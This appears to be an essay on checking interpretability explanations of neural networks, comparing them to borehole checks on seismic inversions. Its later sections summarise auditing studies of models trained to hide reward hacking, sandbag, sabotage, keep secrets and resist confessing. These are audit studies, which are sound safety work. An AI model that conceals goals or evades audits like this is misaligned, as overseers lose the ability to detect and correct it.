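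The evidence from swapping internal states is weaker. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped these states between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94 percent of the time. But they made the swaps late in the network, where the state may already contain the answer. In that case, the swap would succeed even if the model had reached the two answers by different routes.

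The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1 percent on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On a second task, which tested subject-verb agreement, the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

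Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and describe several mechanisms as one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) warns that averaging over many examples can cause this. Its method sorts the examples into clusters and finds a circuit for each. In Llama-3.1-8B, some of these circuits worked on each other's inputs and others did not. In one case, a circuit found on problems with three operands also handled problems with two, but the two-operand circuit could not handle three. Finding this required testing each circuit on the other's inputs, because comparing their edges would not have revealed it.

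### Neurons or learned features?

The circuits described so far consist of large components, mainly attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons. Choosing different parts can change whether two circuits look alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, one search method found circuits that shared 62 to 100 percent of their components, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Circuits made of individual neurons overlapped by at most 19 percent, except on two closely related sets of exam questions.

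Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for better parts than heads or neurons, but several sets of features can rebuild the same activations. Suppose a network represents an object by adding a colour vector to a shape vector. The vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the inputs are blue squares, blue triangles, red squares and red triangles. An autoencoder with four units could use one for each colour and one for each shape. Two units would be active on every input, each with strength 1, for a total activity of 2. The autoencoder could instead use one unit for each combination, such as "blue square". Each input would then need only one active unit, with strength √2, or about 1.41.

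Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly. The penalty on activity favours the combinations, even if later layers of the network use colour and shape separately. Regularisation plays much the same role in seismic inversion, where it selects among models that fit the data equally well.

In practice, the penalty does not lead to a single answer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. In autoencoders with about 131,000 units, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across different starting weights. Autoencoders with the penalty were more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the most active units.

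Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses. The other 70 percent are not necessarily spurious. If a model has far more features than an autoencoder has units, two autoencoders could each find a different set of real features.

Neurons are already part of the model, so they don't depend on a second network's starting weights. Researchers had largely given up on them as basic units because a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026)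 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These findings conflict less with the older view than they seem to. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron with two functions can count as two units with one function each. Anthropic's result allows a neuron to contribute different concepts on different inputs.

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, researchers would still have to work out which neurons produce a given answer. Goodfire removed 18 neurons associated with *The Lion King* from a large model, and its answer to a riddle changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how many neurons such a change needs, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

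The questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, to see whether the model would now prefer "France" to "Paris". Replacing the activations of the full group of 12 changed the preference on 28 of 32 questions across three models, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. Yavuz identified these pairs by comparing the scores of the two answers and did not check what the models would then write.

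The neurons' effects were nearly additive, much like those of the ten edges in the toy example, so two separate subsets could each be enough to overturn a narrow lead. Consistent with this, separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead and in 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz calls this exploratory because the cutoff between small and large leads came from looking at one model's results.

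A group of neurons can also affect an answer without holding any information about it. In another experiment, a model answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent, but replacing their values with those from a different question changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on that constant signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about the particular country or city.

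### Too few tests or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of non-uniqueness. Underspecification means that there are too few data or tests to tell rival explanations apart. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, so more than one explanation may be correct. Only underspecification affects seismic surveys, because the ground has just one arrangement of layers.

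The paper's minimal example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The output is still always right if you set one unit to zero and keep the other. A alone, B alone, and both together are therefore three circuits that fit. Choosing the smallest doesn't single one out, because A alone and B alone are the same size.

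Interventions can distinguish these circuits. If you set A to 1 while X is 0, the full network returns 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result, so the correct explanation is that the network has two routes. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

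According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, and overdetermination by making more targeted interventions. It associates underspecification mainly with methods that predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination mainly with methods that intervene, such as circuit discovery. But a single method can have both problems, so researchers need to diagnose each result separately.

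The differences between sparse autoencoders are a case of underspecification, because reconstructing the activations is too weak a test to choose between sets of features. The XOR neuron that can be read as "not both" or "neither" is another case. The 85 perfect XOR circuits could reflect either underspecification or redundancy, since a circuit may still work after deletions because four inputs are too few to expose the damage or because the network has another route that does the same job.

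Experiments that disable part of a model support overdetermination more clearly. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the indirect object task, disabled the attention heads that supply the right name in GPT-2 and found that other heads, which had been mostly inactive, took over. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in other experiments and named it the hydra effect.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from such backups because the circuits are all active when the model runs normally. That would also be overdetermination, but the model failed after they deleted one circuit, which counts against overdetermination. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence directly supports two sources of variation, an unstable search and several subgraphs that do the same job, but leaves open whether the model contains independent pathways. To show that it does, researchers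 would have to disable each proposed pathway in turn and confirm that the behaviour survives, then disable them all and show that it fails.

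## What in a neural network could play the part of a borehole log?

A well log is a good check on a seismic inversion because both give the rock's acoustic impedance, but from different physical measurements. If the two agree, and nobody used the log to build the inversion, the agreement is unlikely to come from a wrong wavelet or background trend.

Researchers can already read every value in a neural network that an instrument could record. *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* (2026) contrasts deep rock, which nobody can observe directly, with distant galaxies, which astronomers can. A network is easier to observe than either, but researchers lack a trusted statement of what these values do. No instrument could return a statement such as "This attention head copies names", and the field hasn't settled what such a statement should contain. Acoustic impedance has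 one definition, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

The counterpart of a log would therefore be a second source of information about what a part of the network does, independent of the method that produced the explanation. No published work appears to use well logs as a model for checking claims about networks, so the comparison here is a new argument. The closest is *Neural-networks for geophysicists and their application to seismic data interpretation* (2019), which treats a network as a forward problem and its training as the inverse problem. Its inverse problem is to find weights that fit the training data, whereas interpretability researchers start with the weights and look for a description of them.

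### How a network differs from buried rock

A borehole log that shows dolerite at a given point rules out granite there, because rock at any point has only one composition. But a network may contain more than one mechanism, so evidence for one does not rule out another. A check can also show that a mechanism is present without showing that the network depends on it.

More varied tests help with this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding new kinds of test can shrink the set of perfectly fitting explanations but not enlarge it. In its example with units A and B, forcing each unit on in turn left only the circuit that contains both, so we should not expect a good series of tests to end with a single route.

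Wells are expensive to drill, but an intervention on a network usually needs only another run of the model. Researchers can also repeat an analysis on randomised versions of the network and compare the results, and twenty versions are enough for a p-value just under 0.05. They can test even the parts of the network that are unimportant according to an explanation, whereas oil companies rarely drill in places that their interpreters dismissed.

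Tests that take little effort to run are also easy to misuse. Someone who runs 1,000 interventions and reports only the 50 that came out as predicted has selected the evidence. Even a large number of tests may not include one that distinguishes between the rival explanations.

Researchers also have the advantage of being able to run the network itself, whereas a synthetic seismogram is only an approximation. Geophysicists have to tolerate some mismatch at a well because noise or a wrong wavelet may cause it. If an explanation predicts that a network will output 12 and it outputs 9, measurement noise cannot be the reason. A failed prediction is therefore more informative than a mismatch at a well, although researchers still have to decide how many exceptions an approximate explanation may have.

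This exactness helps less when a prediction succeeds, because an intervention can produce the predicted output for the wrong reason, for example by activating a different pathway from the one under study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that when one explanation scores highly on interchange interventions, an incompatible one can score just as well.

The last difference is how far a result extends. A log gives information about the rock near the hole, and geophysicists can estimate how near the rock must be, as Sams and Carter did for the Gulf of Thailand. Nobody has a comparable measure of distance between networks.

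In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two networks might correspond. They might do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit in similar positions, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia model and nine training runs per size that differed only in random seed.

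The heads emerged very consistently after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing, even among models of the same size. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the output, so the result does not show that they do the same job.

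Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar pattern in work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that high-level mechanisms stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training while the neurons involved changed. *Position* concludes that a claim like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is too specific to be a stable finding. A check on one network may therefore support a broad claim about another, but a claim about particular neurons has to be checked on the network that contains them.

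### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if it uses a different method and data that were not used to fit the explanation, if rival explanations predict different results, and if someone states the prediction before running the check.

Checking a result by a different method protects against shared errors. For example, comparing wells cannot reveal a timing error common to all their ties to the seismic data. Two circuit searches that delete edges in the same way can also agree because they share a flaw.

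Testing an explanation on new data can show whether it fits only the examples that suggested it. Biderman and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, an early language model, in which single neurons seemed to stand for simple concepts, partly because each data set contained a narrow range of sentences. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing explanations on inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but easier shortcuts should fail.

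That recommendation also helps with the condition about rival explanations. At the Swedish borehole COSC-2, the strong reflection at 1,250 metres fitted both the expected fault and the volcanic rock, so it could not be used to tell which was there.

Stating a prediction beforehand prevents researchers from adjusting their explanation to fit the result. The drillers at KTB had a predicted depth for the fault before they reached it, whereas the geophysicists at Kola matched reflectors to rocks they already knew were there.

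Biderman and colleagues describe how the developers of Pythia predicted that language models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later studies with new methods did. Biderman and colleagues present this as good scientific practice, and the new methods may well have been better. But if researchers always respond to a failed prediction by changing their methods until it succeeds, stating the prediction beforehand achieves little. They also need to say in advance what result would count against it.

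These conditions differ from the usual ways of scoring an explanation. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it names cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it. None requires comparing the explanation with a serious rival, so two incompatible explanations could score equally high on all five.

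### How much a check can change

A small calculation shows why rival explanations matter. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and there are three possible explanations. The model may copy the name that appears once, suppress the name that appears twice, or choose the name that comes first. Each explanation starts with a probability of one third.

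A researcher takes the internal state that is supposed to hold the name for copying and replaces it with one from a prompt about Anna. The check passes if the model now answers "Anna". Suppose the probability of passing is 0.9 if the copying explanation is right and 0.3 under each of the others, since the swapped state might carry the answer for some other reason. If the check passes, Bayes' theorem gives

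P(copying | pass) = (⅓ × 0.9) / (⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.3) = 0.6

and the other two explanations fall to 0.2 each. If the check fails, copying drops to about 0.07.

Now suppose that the researcher instead tries new prompts with the same layout, where the right name still comes first and appears once. All three explanations predict success with probability 0.9, so

P(copying | pass) = (⅓ × 0.9) / (⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.9) = ⅓

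and nothing has changed. A thousand prompts of this kind would not help either, although the model's high score on them might look impressive.

The result of 0.6 also depends on the list of explanations being complete, a weakness shared by probabilistic seismic inversion. If a fourth explanation would pass the Anna check with probability 0.9, and all four started at one quarter, copying would reach only 0.375.

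The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is right, which is reasonable for rock but not for a network. If the model might contain two routes, each sufficient alone, the list of explanations should be "copying only", "suppression only" and "both". The researcher can then disable each route in turn. Suppose the model still answers correctly with probability 0.9 if a working route remains and 0.1 if none does. If it answers correctly when copying is disabled, "suppression only" and "both" are equally likely, at about 0.47 each. If it also answers correctly when only suppression is disabled, the probability of "both" rises to about 0.82.

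### Candidate checks

Five kinds of evidence could partly serve as a borehole log for a neural network. Researchers can build a network with a known mechanism, train a known property into one, prove a statement about a network's outputs, hold back some interventions for testing, or use the record of how the network developed during training.

| Check | Different route? | Data not used in fitting? | Do rivals predict different results? | Prediction stated beforehand? |
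|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in mechanism | Yes, the design is known | Yes, if researchers tuned the method on other networks | Yes, for the test network | Yes, the answer exists before the test |
| Trained-in property | Yes for the property, no for the mechanism | Yes, if the testers have not seen the training data | Only if they disagree about the property | Yes, the trainers know the answer |
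| Exact proof | Partly, it uses the same weights but no sampling | Yes, it covers every input within its scope | Often not, if they agree about the outputs | Yes, the statement comes before the proof |
| Held-out intervention | No, it repeats the same kind of measurement | Yes | Only if researchers choose it to separate them | Only if researchers record it |
| Training record | Partly, it adds the network's history | Yes, if the explanation came from the finished model | Sometimes, mainly if researchers also change the training | Rarely so far |

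A built-in mechanism comes closest to meeting these conditions for a log, because its designers know the answer without using an interpretability method. But it tests the method, and the result may not carry over to a network that nobody designed. Chen and colleagues, who found the two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2, also object that the usual scoring on benchmarks of this kind assumes a single correct circuit. A method that always returns one circuit can score perfectly on such a benchmark and still miss a second circuit in an ordinary model.

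With a trained-in property, the known answer is narrower. The researchers who trained the model with the 2024 trigger knew what it would do and when, but not which parts of the network detected the year. They could therefore use the model to test a method for detecting the trigger, but not to check a detailed account of the circuit.

A proof can be the most certain of the five without establishing how the network works. For example, a proof that a small network computes XOR correctly on all four inputs would hold whether its neurons computed "not both" or "neither". The proof would have to include a statement about the neurons to distinguish between these two explanations.

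Held-out interventions resemble the shots that Yu and colleagues withheld from their seismic inversions. They can expose an explanation that fits only the interventions used to find it, but they rely on the same assumptions as those interventions. Their great advantage is that researchers can apply them to the network being explained and design them to test where explanations disagree.

### What training records can show

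Researchers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and sometimes they also keep the training data in the order it was used. They can then reload an earlier version of the network and run it. Geologists have no such record of a rock and have to reconstruct its history from its present state.

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the best-studied case. Olsson and colleagues measured how much models gain from a longer context by subtracting the loss (prediction error) at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. This measure improved sharply during the short period when the heads formed, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training.

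Two things that happen together may both be caused by a third, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. The circuit normally needs a first layer to pass on information about the previous token. They built this step into the attention calculation, so the circuit needed only one layer. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. We would have little reason to expect either result if the heads had merely formed at the same time as the real cause.

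Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the training data instead. They estimated the influence of each training sample z on an attention head as

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where L(z) is the model's loss on that sample, f measures how well the head does its job, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients ∇ cover only the head's own weights. Roughly, the formula predicts how f would change if the sample counted for slightly more in training.

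They then retrained four small Pythia models over the period in which the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect. The models' ability to use context, measured on a separate set of texts, rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

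Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence that the heads support learning from context, but another explanation would also fit. The influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX and strings of nonsense. Such text might teach a model several ways to use earlier context, and induction heads are only one of them. The experiment would then give much the same result, and they accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

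The two experiments are stronger evidence together because a rival explanation would have to account for both results. Changing the architecture might help a model use context by some route other than induction heads, but the training data stays the same, so repetitive text cannot explain the improvement. The experiment that changes the data keeps the architecture fixed, so its result cannot be a side effect of an architectural change.

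The data experiment also gives some evidence about transfer between networks. Chen, Luo and Pan generated artificial training text from patterns found in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and used it to train larger ones. In the 160-million-parameter model, this text raised the head score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on that model's own patterns raised it only to 0.521. No larger model was retrained, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in a model with billions of parameters.

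Training records can also provide evidence against an explanation. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of image, and they once seemed a promising way to understand the network. Later work found that such neurons can harm performance. Biderman and colleagues report that Ranadive and colleagues explained this by identifying the neurons as leftovers from an early stage of training. That history would have been hard to infer from the finished network alone.

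Researchers can also copy parts of a network from one checkpoint into another. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training at which a language model does worse than at both earlier and later checkpoints. It proposes that the model has already learned to promote a repeated name but is still poor at suppressing it. To test this, it transplants weights learned later into the model at this stage and checks whether the model's answers improve.

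The main weakness of training records is that researchers usually consult them with hindsight. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour comes from people who analysed the finished mechanism and then looked back through the checkpoints. Someone who already knows when an ability appeared can pick a measure that happens to rise just before it.

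There are exceptions in small networks. Some networks get their training examples right long before they succeed on new ones, a delay called grokking. Varma and colleagues explained it as competition between a circuit that memorises examples and one that computes a general rule. They predicted that a network could go back to memorising if trained further on too little data, and that a network trained on an intermediate amount would generalise only partly. Both predictions came true. Barez and colleagues caution that these networks differ from language models in many ways, including how many times they are trained on the same data.

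Outsiders often cannot run such tests, because most developers do not release checkpoints or repeat training runs with different random seeds. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as model families that researchers can use.

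## How do interpretability methods do on networks whose answer is known?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose transistors and connections are all known. They simulated the chip running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. The loss of some transistors stopped only one game. Each of these transistors does a small piece of arithmetic or control that the game happens to need, but someone who didn't know the design might have thought they were specific to that game and called them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording concluded that the standard analyses found real patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

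Interpretability researchers run similar tests on neural networks in which they have planted a mechanism or, more often, a property such as a secret goal.

### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr, a tool from Lindner and colleagues, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The user writes the program in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations gather information from other positions in the text, and Tracr turns these into attention heads. Others work on each position separately and become multilayer perceptrons. Each variable in the program gets its own place in the activations.

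One such program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Given "x a c x", a multilayer perceptron marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to and including each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Anyone who has the program knows that the network computes the fractions this way.

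The resulting networks look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero. A circuit search might succeed on such a network only because the network contains so little besides the circuit.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more natural networks to follow the circuits of Tracr programs. They started from an existing training method that uses interchange interventions. The method makes the same swap in the program and in the matching part of the network, then adjusts the network's weights to bring the two outputs closer.

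That method can miss components that affect the output. Suppose component A is supposed to compute 3x + 2, and the network's output is the sum of A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. The output is always right, and swapping in A's value for another input, x′, also gives the right result, because B and C still cancel. But B and C both affect the output even though they are not in the circuit. For example, replacing B alone with its value for x′ changes the output by x′ − x.

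To close the loophole, Gupta and colleagues also swapped components that should not affect the output, and penalised the network whenever swapping them did. They trained 16 networks until every swap in the validation data gave the expected output, and added one that follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. They later expanded the collection to 86 networks.

The planted circuits did well when tested with the kind of swap used in training. Swapping a single component outside the circuit changed the output in at most 9 percent of cases, and usually in none. The circuits did worse on harsher tests. In one network, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed the output 75 percent of the time.

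Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the outside components at once with their average activations. In the network that computes the fraction of x's, no output then stayed within 0.05 of its original value. About 84 percent stayed within 0.25, but that is a loose standard for a number between 0 and 1. Networks that sort tokens into categories did better, with accuracies between 63 and 100 percent.

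Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct. They also note that researchers widely regard zeroing activations as unreliable, and that changing many components at once can push any network into states it never normally reaches. So even for these networks, the "known" answer depends partly on which test one trusts.

### Which searches find the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues scored five circuit searches by how well each ranked the network's edges. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

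ACDC, which tests and deletes edges one at a time, did significantly better than three of the other four methods. Earlier comparisons had found no clear difference between ACDC and one of these, subnetwork probing, but they relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. On networks whose circuits are known, a difference between the two as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 4 times in 10,000.

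The fourth alternative, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes) over several steps, did about as well as ACDC. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect instead of swapping every edge in turn. The plain version, without the averaging, did poorly.

The way the circuits were planted may partly explain that result. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. Small gradients would handicap a method that relies on them, and ordinary networks might not have this problem.

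Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, trained another network to follow a known circuit for indirect object identification. Here plain attribution patching did fairly well. They also ran the methods on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit, and scored the results by faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

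Here m measures how strongly the network favours one answer over another, and "nothing" is the network with every component replaced. If f is 1, the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues calculated f for circuits of many sizes and averaged its distance from 1, so a smaller average is better.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
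|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swapping each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, swapped signals | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, swapped signals, averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Swapping each edge in turn gave the best result on GPT-2, but on the known circuit it usually ranked true edges below false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They add that testing edges one at a time can miss what happens when several change together.

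The two plain versions of attribution patching replace an edge's signal with either its average or its value on another prompt. They did about equally well on the known circuit, but the version that uses values from another prompt did far better on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the faithfulness score also uses values from another prompt. A method can therefore score much higher on faithfulness by resembling the test, without being better at finding the mechanism.

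The AUROC scores come from a single network, and random scoring gave 0.44 instead of 0.5, so a gap of 0.05 may be noise. The columns also describe different networks, so the table cannot show that any particular circuit in GPT-2 is wrong.

### Scores without a known answer

The planted circuit is the only part of the benchmark with a known mechanism. The other circuit tasks use four ordinary language models and cover indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science.

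A second part of the benchmark tests whether a model contains a variable that researchers have proposed, such as the carried 1 in addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries over, while 30 + 47 has no carry. If certain activations hold the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search generally did best on this part. It learns which directions in activation space to swap by training them until the swaps have the effects the proposed algorithm predicts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

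No method located the carried 1 well. Results were at chance in Gemma-2, and the best method reached 65 percent in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may not have a carry variable. The low scores could therefore mean either that the methods failed or that there was no variable to find. Planting the variable would have ruled out the second explanation.

Later entries scored higher. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results from combining several circuit searches and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. In the part on variables, methods that allow nonlinear relationships between activations and variables improved scores substantially. These methods may describe the models better, but a more flexible method can also fit a wrong hypothesis more easily. Researchers would need networks whose variables they already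 know to tell which has happened.

### Searching for a hidden goal

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a problem and other people try to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

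Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a version with AI agents, which researchers can restart as often as they like. One agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

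Pooling helped less than might be expected. If the ten runs were independent, at least one would succeed about 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The runs may have failed in similar ways, which would fit Anthropic's observation that agents fixated on their early hypotheses, or the pooling step may have missed correct answers.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning the game. It developed the agent on the same game it used as the test, so the test was not blind and the success rates may be too high.

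Other games have produced different results. Taylor and colleagues used models trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that questioning these models was not enough to identify them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person working with an auditing agent on models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic. The person and agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

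The test needs harmless models because an auditor could otherwise get a perfect score by suspecting every model. Tossing a coin for each of the five models would classify them all correctly only about 3 percent of the time. But the saboteurs did not try to hide their aims, so the result may not carry over to models that do.

### Does reading the activations beat asking questions?

AuditBench compares auditing tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it.

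They then trained the models not to confess, again by two methods. One showed the model answers that kept the behaviour hidden, for questions that had previously made it confess. The other also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of every run it made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with various additional tools.

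| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
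| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to activations, but they need more control over the text than a public chat window normally allows. Their advantage came from a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts, and they did not help without it.

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had been trained on documents and not penalised for confessing. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models that had been penalised for confessing, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. Pushing activations towards honesty was especially harmful, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed false leads.

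Questioning did not work well on every model either. Among models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

These results depend on the agent as well as the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without generated prompts, the agent never used it. In another case, a sparse autoencoder turned up features for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good lead, because the planted behaviour was to write code that only returns the tests' expected answers, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help from the tools' design.

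The scores also leave out false alarms, because nine wrong guesses don't lower a score if the tenth is right. And Sheshadri and colleagues had used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that questioning usually worked better than interpretability methods. They trained one model to know a secret word, another to follow coded instructions, and a third to know the user's gender, and trained each to deny its secret. A small AI auditor then tried to guess the secrets. For the coded instructions and the user's gender, the auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the model was forced to start its reply with given words or made to write the user's message.

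Tools that read activations helped less. When someone asks for a secret directly, a model can refuse without using the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations. A tool can only find information that the network is using or storing while processing the input being studied.

### Finding the property or finding the mechanism

In these audits, an auditor succeeded by naming a goal, a habit or a secret, or by picking out a saboteur. None of the audits required the auditor to explain how the model produced its behaviour.

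Many of the successful methods reveal little about the mechanism. Searching the training data doesn't involve looking inside the network. Having a model continue raw text worked best on models trained on documents, probably because those models produced text like the documents. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model with this behaviour write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent asked follow-up questions and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it had been planted.

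Tools that read activations can also help uncover a model's behaviour without explaining what causes it. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation but not of regulation in general. On one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder helped because features related to AI governance led the agent to the right topic, but the agent still had to question the model to learn its attitude. Nobody tested whether those features caused the sceptical answers.

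As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to each model as it was before it learned its secret. The tools then didn't help the auditor, except slightly on the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came from the training that planted the secret. This makes it much less likely that the auditor was reading a secret into meaningless output, but it doesn't show how the model uses or withholds the secret.

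Sheshadri and colleagues stored the planted behaviour in a separate set of weights, so they know every weight that changed. But as with the 2024 trigger, they don't know the mechanism, such as what steps lead from a question about foreign policy to an answer that favours Russia.

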